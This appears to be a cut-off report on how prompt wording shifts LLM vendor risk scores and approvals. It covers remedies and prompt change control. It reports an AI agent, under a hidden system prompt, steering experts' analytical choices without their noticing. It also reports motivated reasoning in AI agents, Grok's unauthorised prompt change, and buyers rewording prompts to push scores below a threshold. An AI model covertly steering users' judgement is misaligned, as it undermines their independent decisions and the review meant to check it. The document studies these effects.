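*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test. It uses 544 prompts that are easy for people, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed across repeated runs and the related versions, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

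A drop like this is partly arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The drop to 86% could therefore occur without any effect from wording. The versions within a family also differ in their objects or layout, as Faisal notes, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions partly because at least one model had failed them. The exam is better evidence that stronger models are more consistent. The gap between the families a model solved at least once and those it solved reliably ranged from 7.6 points in the best model to 80.1 in the worst.

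In *EconEvals*, newer models also tended to be more consistent when choosing between money now and money later, in that their answers fit a single interest rate more closely. But in a second task, which traded a company's revenue against equal pay for its workers, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 varied more from run to run than the older GPT-4o. Both tasks used a fixed prompt, so these results concern consistency under one wording.

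For firms, a trend by model age would matter most in framing, but the accounts conflict. According to Auburn University, Stace Sirmans, Javad Keshavarz and Cayman Seagraves asked 48 models 25 investment questions, each in a neutral and a biased form. In one pair, a bond had either a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating or a 10% chance of losing it, much like the change from retention to churn in the CFA Institute experiment. They found newer models less prone to framing but more averse to losses. Powell, in *Does AI accentuate investor biases?*, draws on two other studies to suggest that the problem may be worse in more sophisticated models.

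Both could be right if they refer to different biases. A model may respond less to the way a bond is described and still weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain. LeCompte reports in *AIs Only Human?* that the paper behind Auburn's account covers 11 biases. If the 25 questions were spread evenly, each bias would be tested by two or three of them, which is weak evidence for a trend in any one bias. The framing effect that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is another reason not to treat the problem as solved.

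Model size doesn't reliably predict the effect either. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models moral dilemmas and stated a person's gender and race either outright or in a logic puzzle that the model had to solve first. On average, the puzzle raised the rate at which models turned against the person by 4.4 points. The researchers conclude that the leading commercial models shifted least and smaller open ones most. But Gemma 2, with only 9 billion parameters, was among the models that shifted least, and three models, including the small GPT-OSS 20B, moved in the person's favour. Solving the puzzle is also extra work for the model, which makes this a more demanding change than a rewording.

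Gan and colleagues' five agreement questions give a cleaner comparison because only the wording changed. The table lists the models by how many of the stereotypes they agreed with, fewest first.

| Model | Range of agreement across five wordings, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.0 |
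| LLaMA-3 70B | 14.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2 Lite | 7.5 |

The oldest model, LLaMA-3 70B, had the widest range, but the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close, and GPT-5.4 did no better than DeepSeek V3. GPT-OSS 20B may look steady partly because it agreed with the fewest statements, which left its score little room to fall. That does not explain why the ranges for Claude and Gemini differ by a factor of two, since the two models rank next to each other in agreement. Age, size and distance from 50% agreement do not explain the difference either. It may come from how each company trained its model, which the study did not examine.

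## How a shifted score becomes a different decision

The number of decisions that a change of wording alters depends mainly on how many vendors score close to the threshold, which is 70 in the manufacturer's tool.

### A 3-point shift across 10,000 vendors

Suppose the manufacturer has 10,000 vendors whose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 12. If a new wording adds d points to every score, the number of vendors that reach 70 is

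N = 10,000 × [1 − Φ((70 − 50 − d) / 12)]

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Wording | Average score | Vendors escalated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 478 | |
| Adds 3 points | 53 | 783 | 305 more (+64%) |
| Subtracts 3 points | 47 | 276 | 202 fewer (−42%) |

The higher-scoring wording has a flip rate of only 3%, because most vendors' scores are far from 70. But 39% of the vendors it escalates would have gone through ordinary approval under the original wording. If an enhanced review takes six hours, the extra 305 reviews take 1,830 hours, roughly a year's work for one analyst. A department that gets no extra staff will have to hurry its other reviews, so the new wording also affects vendors whose own decisions didn't flip.

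With a threshold of 50, the same shift would raise the number of escalated vendors by 20%, from 5,000 to 5,987. With a threshold of 80, it would nearly double the number, from 62 to 122. A firm that can investigate only its riskiest vendors sets a high threshold, where a small shift causes the largest percentage change in workload.

Three points out of 100 is a modest shift. As a share of the scale, it is less than half the increase that the loss wording produced in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Real scores may also cluster at certain values rather than follow a smooth curve. If a model often returns 68, a small upward shift could push many vendors over the threshold.

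The vendors whose decisions change are all borderline, which limits the harm. The 202 that drop out scored between 70 and 73 under the original wording, and many of them are probably harmless. But a borderline score can still have serious consequences for a person or company, such as a refused loan.

### When every case shifts the same way

Before the manufacturer had a tool, many analysts might have scored its vendors, some strictly and some leniently. If their errors averaged zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 129 vendors that belong below 70 would score above it, and about 77 that belong above it would score below. Escalations would rise from 478 to about 530, because more vendors sit just below the threshold than just above it. A template that adds 3 points to every score would produce 305 extra escalations, with no errors in the other direction to offset them.

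Scattered errors can still do more damage if they are large. If the analysts' errors had a standard deviation of 8 points, they would escalate about 828 vendors, more than the template does, and many of them wrongly. Analysts who trained together may also share a bias.

However, scattered errors are easier to notice. If two analysts score the same file at 66 and 73, someone can ask why. If two employees run the file through the same template, both scores contain the same 3-point shift, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Once a firm has found a uniform shift, it can correct it by raising the threshold to 73, but this doesn't work for the part of the wording effect that raises some vendors' scores and lowers others'.

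Two departments with different templates may treat identical vendors differently. Suppose purchasing uses the wording that adds 3 points and logistics uses the one that subtracts 3. Of the 10,000 vendors, 507 would go to enhanced review in purchasing but not in logistics, which is more than the original wording escalates in total. This might not show in the firm's overall figures. If each department handled half the vendors, purchasing would escalate about 392 and logistics about 138, for a combined rate of 5.3%, compared with 4.8% under the original wording. Comparing the two departments would show the gap, but a manager could easily attribute it to purchasing having riskier vendors.

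### Rewording until the score suits

The wording changes so far have been accidental, but a buyer who needs the customs broker approved by Friday can also change the wording on purpose. If the first score is 74, the buyer can keep rephrasing the question and rerunning the file until the score falls below 70.

The earlier test example gave a single run under a randomly chosen wording an error with a standard deviation of 6 points. For a vendor whose average over all acceptable wordings is 74, the chance of scoring below 70 in one run is then about 25%. If the buyer uses a fresh wording each time, the chance of at least one such score after k attempts is

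P = 1 − (1 − 0.25)ᵏ

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 58% after three attempts, 77% after five and 95% after ten (using the unrounded 25.2% per attempt). The lowest of five scores would average about 67. For a vendor whose average is 85, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be only about 6%, so random rewording mostly helps borderline vendors.

Buyers can learn which phrases lower the score and reuse them. Stating a preference before asking the question may be one such phrase, since it made almost every model in Parikh's experiment more agreeable. A buyer may not intend to cheat and may believe that the second wording explains the request better. But a buyer who accepts a 68 straight away and questions a 74 will end up with scores that are too low.

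If the tool stores one score per vendor and each run overwrites the last, the record will contain only the 68, the final prompt and matching reasons. A reviewer will not know that the same file scored 76, 73 and 71 that morning. The 68 is much weaker evidence when it is the lowest of four scores than when it is the only one. Logs and permissions can limit this kind of rewording, provided the firm keeps every attempt.

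The temptation may be greater when an AI agent, a model that can carry out several steps on its own, prepares the whole recommendation. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers under different framings. In all three subject areas, agents concluded "yes" most often when the framing matched beliefs they had already expressed, and least often when it opposed them. The framing also changed how some agents did the analysis. A buyer's description of the broker could therefore affect which checks an agent runs as well as the score it gives.

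Evidence on how readily staff get around controls is indirect. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. Deploying AI tools is only loosely comparable to a buyer pushing to get a vendor approved.

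### What a human reviewer can catch

In the manufacturer's process, analysts review only the vendors that score 70 or above. They can clear some of the 305 extra vendors that reach 70 under the higher-scoring wording, but they never see the 202 that fall below it under the lower-scoring wording. Firms often rely on a person to catch the tool's mistakes, but a person who reviews only cases above a threshold can correct false alarms and not missed cases, unless the firm also checks a sample of the vendors it approved.

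Even the files that reach a reviewer may not get an independent judgement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They write that companies tell users to double-check AI output but give them almost no means to do it well, and that long use of automation weakens the skills needed for checking. Theirs is a position paper based on earlier research. A randomised trial published in October 2026 provides more direct evidence.

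### A trial with 50 analysts

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reports the trial, which Anthropic ran to find out whether experts who work with an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises it. The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a measure. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data for an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its farms, and the participants had to estimate the service's benefit and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it.

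*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions the work involved and both options for each. A competent analyst could defend either option.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' levels, adjusted for other differences | Compare how farms changed over time |
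| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue the service | Roll it out |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers put the result in a hidden system prompt and did not tell the participants. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that they also instructed the agent to stay honest, leave the data intact and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The experiment therefore tested whether a prompt that people never saw could change their decisions.

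On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, so the researchers mainly compared participants whose agents favoured opposite options. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%, p < 0.001).

Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. But most participants had not taken a side. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

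The agent's preference had a much weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. It raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The trial was less able to detect an effect on recommendations because each participant made only one, compared with four analytical decisions. It also found no significant effect on how often participants recommended something that contradicted their own estimate (23 points, p = 0.110).

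The agent may still have influenced the recommendation through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, its randomly assigned preferences on the analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. With so few people, the predictions could be less accurate in a new sample. The influence probably worked through a threshold. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4% before it would extend the service. A choice of measure or method that moved the estimate past that level would change the recommendation without further persuasion.

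### What the participants said afterwards

The participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its preferences. Participants who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

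Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the participants or they just went along with it. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the work that have right answers. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

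The trial has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They told the agent to favour one side, and an ordinary agent might do so less forcefully. They used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting most of the data, but after 17 participants had started. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, but 50 people are too few to rule out that experience helps.

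The agents in the trial were told to favour one side, but an agent can have consistent preferences without that instruction. When the researchers ran an agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. In the trial, coin flips spread the agents' influence evenly over both options. If everyone in a firm used the same agent, its usual preferences would push every analyst the same way, much as a shared template pushes every score.

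### What this means for reviewing risk scores

The trial's participants worked for an hour with an agent that argued for its option, whereas an analyst reviewing a vendor's score sees a number in a field, such as 72. The participants were also producing an analysis, while a reviewer checks one that already exists. The 86% therefore can't be used to estimate how often reviewers would uphold a score, and the trial can't show that they would accept a wrong one.

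A tool that prints reasons beside the score is more like the trial, especially if it gives only reasons for concern. But even a bare number can influence an expert. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices influenced them as strongly as they influenced students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it. The same article reports that among 50 professional mammogram readers, the six most skilled got worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

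Expertise seems to help more when there is an error to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, which meant they finished less. In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, neither option was wrong, so there was little to find by checking this way.

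Something similar happens when a prompt's wording moves a score from 68 to 72. An experienced analyst could defend either number, and the reasons given for the 72 may all be accurate. A reviewer who checks for factual errors will probably find none and approve the score, so the approval adds little independent evidence. A statement that the reviewer did not rely on the score adds little more, because the trial's participants rarely mentioned the agent.

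A firm could measure this reliance by giving reviewers old files with a displayed score of either 66 or 74, chosen at random. If they escalated 30% of the files marked 66 and 55% of those marked 74, the displayed score would account for the 25-percentage-point difference. For agents, the researchers suggest presenting the best argument for each option or asking for the user's view first.

### Unchecked outputs and fines

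One survey appears to show that skipping human checks leads to penalties. *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026) reported in November that teams that skip checks on AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as those that don't. The figure seems to come from a survey by Enhesa, which tracks regulatory changes. *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) describes the respondents as sustainability, compliance, safety and legal staff at multinational companies. Forty percent of the compliance teams always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review.

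This is a correlation, and overwork could produce it even if checking made no difference. Suppose half of all teams are overstretched. Of these, 80% skip checks and 30% get fined. Of the well-staffed teams, 20% skip checks and 3% get fined. Within each group, teams that check are fined as often as teams that don't. Then 24.6% of all teams that skip checks are fined, against 8.4% of those that check, a ratio of 2.9. Teams that face more regulation might also have more fines and less time for checking. Some fines may predate the team's use of AI.

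EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) presents the link as causal in its headline and suggests that the fines were larger, but the ratio Hodge reports concerns how many teams were fined. Enhesa has a commercial interest in the finding, since companies that distrust AI guidance may pay for expert information on regulation. The survey asked about guidance on what the rules require. An expert can check that guidance against the text of the law, but a reviewer has no such text to check a vendor's score of 72 against.

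## Designing prompts and systems that depend less on wording

A reviewer who sees a risk score of 72 can't tell that another wording of the prompt would have produced a 68, so a firm has to deal with most of this sensitivity before a person sees the score. It can change the prompt, give the model a narrower task, or combine several scores. Researchers have tested few of these designs on real risk scores, and none fully removes the effect of wording.

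### A fixed template with defined levels

The simplest step is to score every vendor with the same prompt. The designer fixes the task, rubric and scale, and the software inserts only the case file. If the buyer also asks whether anything should stop the firm from signing by Friday, the tool handles that question in a separate request after recording the score.

A good template also defines each score, so the model has less to interpret. Bhaladhare's University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), presents an audit agent that rates how well an organisation controls the risks of its own AI systems. The agent scores each of 30 controls from 0 to 5. A 1 means the organisation only claims to have the control, a 2 that it has made a partial or informal effort, and a 3 that it has a formal policy and applies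 it consistently.

Claude Haiku 4.5 made 90 assessments of invented evidence for three organisations. In 81% of them, its score was within half a point of the consensus of two human assessors, who agreed with each other in 72%. The comparison probably favours the model, because if the assessors gave a 2 and a 3, their consensus score was the average, 2.5, and either score from the model would count as agreement.

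For two controls, one organisation offered only a verbal claim. The model scored each control 1, as the definition requires, but both assessors scored them 3 because they found the claims plausible. A model given definitions can evidently apply a stricter reading than people do, and a firm should decide which reading it wants. Bhaladhare did not compare wordings of the scoring prompt, so the thesis doesn't show that defined levels reduce prompt sensitivity.

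A template keeps the wording consistent, but that wording can still shift the scores, and a new threshold can offset the shift only if it is the same for every vendor. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) found that telling a model what its output was for, such as predicting stock returns, biased its measures of sentiment and competition towards that goal. A template that mentions enhanced review may therefore produce different scores from one that asks only for a rating.

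### Stating a fact both ways

Presenting the positive and negative sides together reduced framing effects more than any other remedy in the CFA Institute experiment. For the customs broker, the template could read "Of 300 shipments, customs cleared 282 (94%) without a query and queried 18 (6%)." Software can fill in this sentence for each case at almost no cost.

One figure still has to come first, so a firm should test both orders. The method also covers only the facts the designer anticipated.

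### Telling the model to avoid bias

An instruction to be unbiased is even easier to add, and in one experiment it worked well. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) created 6,000 versions of 1,000 real US mortgage applications by varying the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Without the instruction, it approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with identical finances. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points had an equivalent effect.

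The researchers then added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. They also tried an instruction to comply with fair lending law.

| Added instruction | Gap in approval rate | Gap in interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Use no bias | About 0 | 0.14 points |
| Comply with fair lending law | About 2.6 points | About 0.25 points |

The remedy was also sensitive to wording, since the legal version had a much smaller effect. "Use no bias" also lowered the rates offered to white applicants by 0.11 points, so a firm that adds such a phrase should recheck its thresholds.

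All eight models in the study, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, recommended higher rates for Black applicants. They were the leading models of April 2024, and the researchers tested the instruction only on GPT-4 Turbo. Slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) for a January conference give the same main results and still use GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. The result may not hold for the models firms use now.

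In the CFA Institute experiment, by contrast, telling models to avoid bias did not significantly reduce the framing effect. The most likely explanation is that the two biases enter the prompt differently. Race had its own line in the mortgage prompt, which a model could ignore to comply, but a model needs the 77% retention rate to produce its score. To avoid the framing effect, it would have to work out the 23% churn and give both descriptions equal weight. Developers may also have trained models more heavily against racial discrimination than against framing. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so these explanations remain untested. PulseAugur's *New DeFrame method tackles framing bias in large language models* describes a similar pattern, in which existing methods improve overall fairness scores but often leave differences between framings.

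However, giving the irrelevant fact its own line doesn't always work. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications. One version placed the applicant in a neighbourhood with a large minority population, and the other in a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level relative to its city. The prompt listed the minority share as a separate field.

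Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. An instruction to disregard neighbourhood demographics cut the average gap for Llama-3.1-8B from 12.0 percentage points to 5.6 but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 4.1 to 4.6. A general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8. Telling Llama to act as a fair lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1.

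The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for denial. The researchers compared these reasons in 60 combinations of model, state and minority group. Without an instruction, the models cited the vague reason "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 combinations. With the general fairness instruction, they did so in 35. A lender that monitored only approvals would miss this change.

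Instructions may work better than these results suggest. Agarwal and colleagues used one chat format for all four models instead of the format each developer had used in training, which may have made the instructions in the system prompt less effective. The applications also lacked credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full application.

In radiology, more specific instructions recovered part of the accuracy that models lost when prompts were misleading. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports a study in which Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues gave ten models 400 exam-style questions with four answer choices each. Some prompts included a confident, expert-like statement, a hint that the more sophisticated answer was better, or a striking but misleading fact.

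| Prompt | Accuracy on text questions | Accuracy on questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Hint towards the sophisticated answer | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Random guessing would get 25% right, so on image questions the prompts must have steered the models towards wrong answers. Instructing the model to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text and 15.8 on images. Showing it an example of a biased prompt that had led to a wrong answer raised accuracy by 4.0 points on text and 24.9 on images. If those gains are averages over the three misleading prompts, the remedies recovered between about a third and three-fifths of the lost accuracy.

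The instruction may have helped here because these cues were separate statements that a model could set aside. A scoring tool could include a similar check for phrases such as "I've settled on this vendor". The firm would have to make sure the check doesn't also lead the model to disregard an analyst's correct observation.

### Extracting facts and scoring them by rule

A firm can also use the model only to answer factual questions about the file and have an ordinary program add up the points. The manufacturer could reuse its old scorecard and add 15 points for a press report that investigators have questioned a current or former director. Suppose vendors with 40 points or more on this new scale go to enhanced review.

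| Question for the model | Answer for the customs broker | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Are any owners unnamed? | Yes, those of the holding company | 20 |
| Is there a match on a sanctions list? | No | 0 |
| Is the vendor's country on the high-risk list? | No | 0 |
| Is the vendor less than five years old? | Yes, four years | 10 |
| Are its finances weak? | No | 0 |
| Has the press reported that investigators questioned a director? | Yes, a former director | 15 |
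| Total | | 45 |

The buyer's deadline can't change how the answers are added up, and an analyst can check each answer against the file, which would be impossible with only a score of 72. However, somebody has to write and defend the rules, and any fact without a rule doesn't affect the score.

Wording can still affect the answers. Suppose the designer replaces "Are any owners unnamed?" with "Are all owners named?" and assigns the 20 points to "no" instead of "yes". The model might answer "no" to the original question because the file names the holding company, and "no" to the new one because the file doesn't name the people behind it. The broker would score 25 with the original question and 45 with the new one, and only the higher score would lead to enhanced review. Rules remove many small shifts in the score, but a single changed answer can now move it by 20 points.

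A more precise question helps, such as "Does the file name every person who owns 25% or more of the vendor, directly or through other companies?" A registry lookup can supply facts like the vendor's age without a model.

Models may also report facts that are not in the file. In Agarwal and colleagues' audit, a finance-trained Llama model often cited credit history as a reason for denial, although the prompt contained none. It cited credit history in 52.6% of denials when the applications came from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% when the same applications came from white ones. A tool can guard against this by requiring an exact quotation with each answer and using a program to confirm that the quotation appears in the file.

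That check won't find anything the model has overlooked. LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* describes research on how models that turn text into measurements omit and add information. To reduce omissions, the tool could put each question to the model in several wordings and send an analyst any adverse fact that appears in the answer to only one of them.

Bhaladhare's audit agent uses rules at a different step, to choose which of the 30 controls apply to a system. A fixed table makes this choice from the system's type, without the language model. The same inputs always select the same controls, which makes audits comparable. But the original table left out two controls that document databases need when the system was a public chatbot or financial advisory tool, on the assumption that these never search such a database. Bhaladhare found the error during testing and added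 a question about databases at the start of the audit. An error in a rule affects every case the rule covers, but anyone can find it by reading the table.

The agent also reintroduces variation in wording at a later step, when Claude rewrites each question to suit the organisation and scores the evidence against the rewritten version. Claude could word the same control differently in another audit of the same organisation. Bhaladhare ran each scenario only once, so the effect on the scores is unknown.

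### Averaging over several wordings

A firm that keeps the model's own score can run each file under several approved wordings and average the scores. The earlier worked example showed why this helps more than repeating one wording, and Gan and colleagues' results on stereotypes are consistent with this. A buyer who can't choose the wording also has fewer chances to lower the score by rephrasing.

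Running five wordings costs five times as much as running one, and people have to confirm that they all describe the same task. The firm should also decide how to treat outliers. If the scores are 66, 67, 68, 69 and 95, the mean is 73, which sends the vendor to enhanced review, while the median is 68. Using the median limits the effect of one faulty prompt. But the 95 could also come from the only wording under which the model detected a sanctions match, so someone should check the reasons given for that score before the tool discards it.

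### Using several models as evaluators

A firm might also average over models, since different models make partly different errors. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Visa Research, shows which errors this can and cannot correct. Five models each described merchants at five risk levels, from very low to very high, and named three merchant types for each level. They had the names of the merchant categories but no transaction data. Each model then scored all five models' descriptions out of 10 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness.

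The researchers measured a judge's bias by comparing its score with those of the other four:

bias = judge's score − average score from the other judges

The table shows each model's bias when it scored its own description. The last column compares that score with the average from 26 payment industry experts.

| Model | Bias, authors shown | Bias, authors hidden | Difference from experts, authors shown |
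|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | −0.16 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 | +1.14 |

Hiding the authors' names reduced the biases but did not reverse any of them. Some of the apparent self-preference is general leniency, because Gemini and Grok also scored other models' work generously.

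Across all the pairings, the models scored an average of 0.46 points higher than the experts. Averaging the five models' scores in a panel would keep that whole error, and the bias formula can't detect it. If every judge were 2 points too generous, the formula would give each a bias of zero. To find a shared error, a firm needs reference cases that people have scored. It can then subtract each model's usual deviation from the human scores. Wang and colleagues suggest both panels and corrections of this kind, but they tested neither.

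The judges scored written analyses, so the 0.46 does not mean that models underrate or overrate merchants' risk. To examine that, the study compared the risk levels that models assigned to merchant types with four years of payment data on fraud, disputes and refunds. For four of the models, the two correlated significantly, at 0.56 to 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. Each correlation covers only 15 merchant types, and some models placed types with low recorded risk in the highest level. The study's estimates of how much each judge varies are less certain, because the prompt appears to ask the model to carry out ten scoring runs itself and report their spread, which may differ from the spread of ten separate requests.

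If all the models in a panel get the same prompt, the prompt's wording can also affect them all in the same way. A stated preference swayed nearly all the models that Parikh tested, so adding models would not have removed that influence. A firm would do better to vary both the models and the wording. But it would have to send confidential vendor files to several model suppliers, which may rule out this design.

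### Sending disagreements to a person

The tool can also run each file under three wordings and have an analyst decide if some scores reach 70 and others don't. Suppose the scores of the manufacturer's 10,000 vendors in the earlier example are their true averages, with about 480 of them at 70 or above. Suppose also that a run under a randomly chosen wording has the 6-point error from the test example.

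| Rule for enhanced review | Vendors an analyst sees | Vendors at 70 or above that the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| One run reaches 70 | About 680 | About 120 |
| At least one of three runs reaches 70 | About 1,220 | About 17 |
| The average of three runs reaches 64.5 | About 1,220 | About 6 |

Sending disagreements to a person prevents most of the misses but adds nearly 80% to the analysts' caseload. Averaging the same runs and lowering the threshold prevents slightly more of them for the same amount of work. But this calculation assumes that all files are equally sensitive to wording. If a few are much more sensitive than the rest, disagreement between runs helps identify them, and a vendor with scores of 45, 60 and 75 may need a closer look more than one with three scores of 65. Neither rule catches a file that gets the same wrong score under every wording.

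The person also has to reach an independent judgement. In Bhaladhare's test, the operator could override any of the 90 scores but changed only two, both because the software had failed to read a document. The two assessors, who scored the evidence without seeing the model's scores, reached a consensus that differed from the model's score by more than half a point in 17 cases. The agent displays six equally prominent buttons with the model's score already selected. This may anchor the operator to the model's score, although Bhaladhare intended the design to prevent anchoring. A firm that wants an analyst to settle a disagreement should therefore ask for the analyst's own score before showing any of the model's.

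## Access to prompts, change control and ongoing evaluation

A firm that has tested and approved a prompt template still has to make sure that nobody changes it unnoticed. A wording that adds 3 points to every score has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold from 70 to 67. Few firms would let one employee lower the threshold without approval, but prompts often get less protection. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which developers changed prompts frequently and with little version control.

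A change of wording is also harder to judge than a change of threshold. Lowering a threshold from 70 to 67 is a change of three points, but nobody can tell by reading the instruction "flag any concerns" how many points it will add to a score. A scoring prompt therefore needs the controls a firm applies to a formula or a written policy, and every change to it needs to be tested.

### Who may write, approve and run a template

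The manufacturer could divide the work on its vendor tool like this.

| Role | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Draft a new version and test it | Approve it |
| Compliance officer who owns the rubric | Approve or reject the draft | Edit it while approving it |
| Engineer | Put the approved version into the live tool | Change its text |
| Analyst | Run files, add evidence, override a score with a reason | Change the template |
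| Buyer | Supply documents about the vendor | Run the tool |

The roles are separate because the people in them have different incentives. The buyer wants the customs broker approved by Friday. A review team with a backlog would welcome a template that escalates fewer vendors, and a designer is likely to favor their own draft. In a firm with a single compliance officer, the second signature could come from internal audit.

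Someone approving a prompt change needs more than the new text. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) lists questions that developers ask about a changed prompt, including what changed, why, and whether the change made the behaviour worse. A change record that reads "version 14, improved wording" doesn't contain enough information to answer any of these questions.

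### The unauthorised change to Grok

Rules about who may edit a prompt achieve little if the software lets people bypass them. One version of xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed that version's system prompt without authorisation, according to an xAI statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in thousands of unrelated conversations. The Decoder reports that xAI has since restored the earlier prompt. The company did not disclose who had changed it.

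*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) presents the case as a failure of version control and calls the change unreviewed. But xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and said someone had circumvented it. The company had also blamed an employee for an unauthorised change in February that briefly made Grok censor some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI seems to have had a rule requiring review but no adequate technical barrier to stop people bypassing it.

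xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that, as IT-Online quotes the statement, the public could comment on every change. That last safeguard soon proved incomplete. In July, Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a system prompt that told it not to worry about offending politically correct people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line was missing from the published history, which xAI updated by hand.

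A firm can close this gap by having the live tool load its template directly from the store of approved versions. The tool can also calculate the template's checksum, a short code that changes if even one character changes, and block scoring if the code doesn't match the approved one.

The May change was noticed quickly because the answers were so strange. An edit that adds 3 points to every vendor's score produces results that look normal, so a firm can't count on its staff to notice it.

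### Free text and expert context

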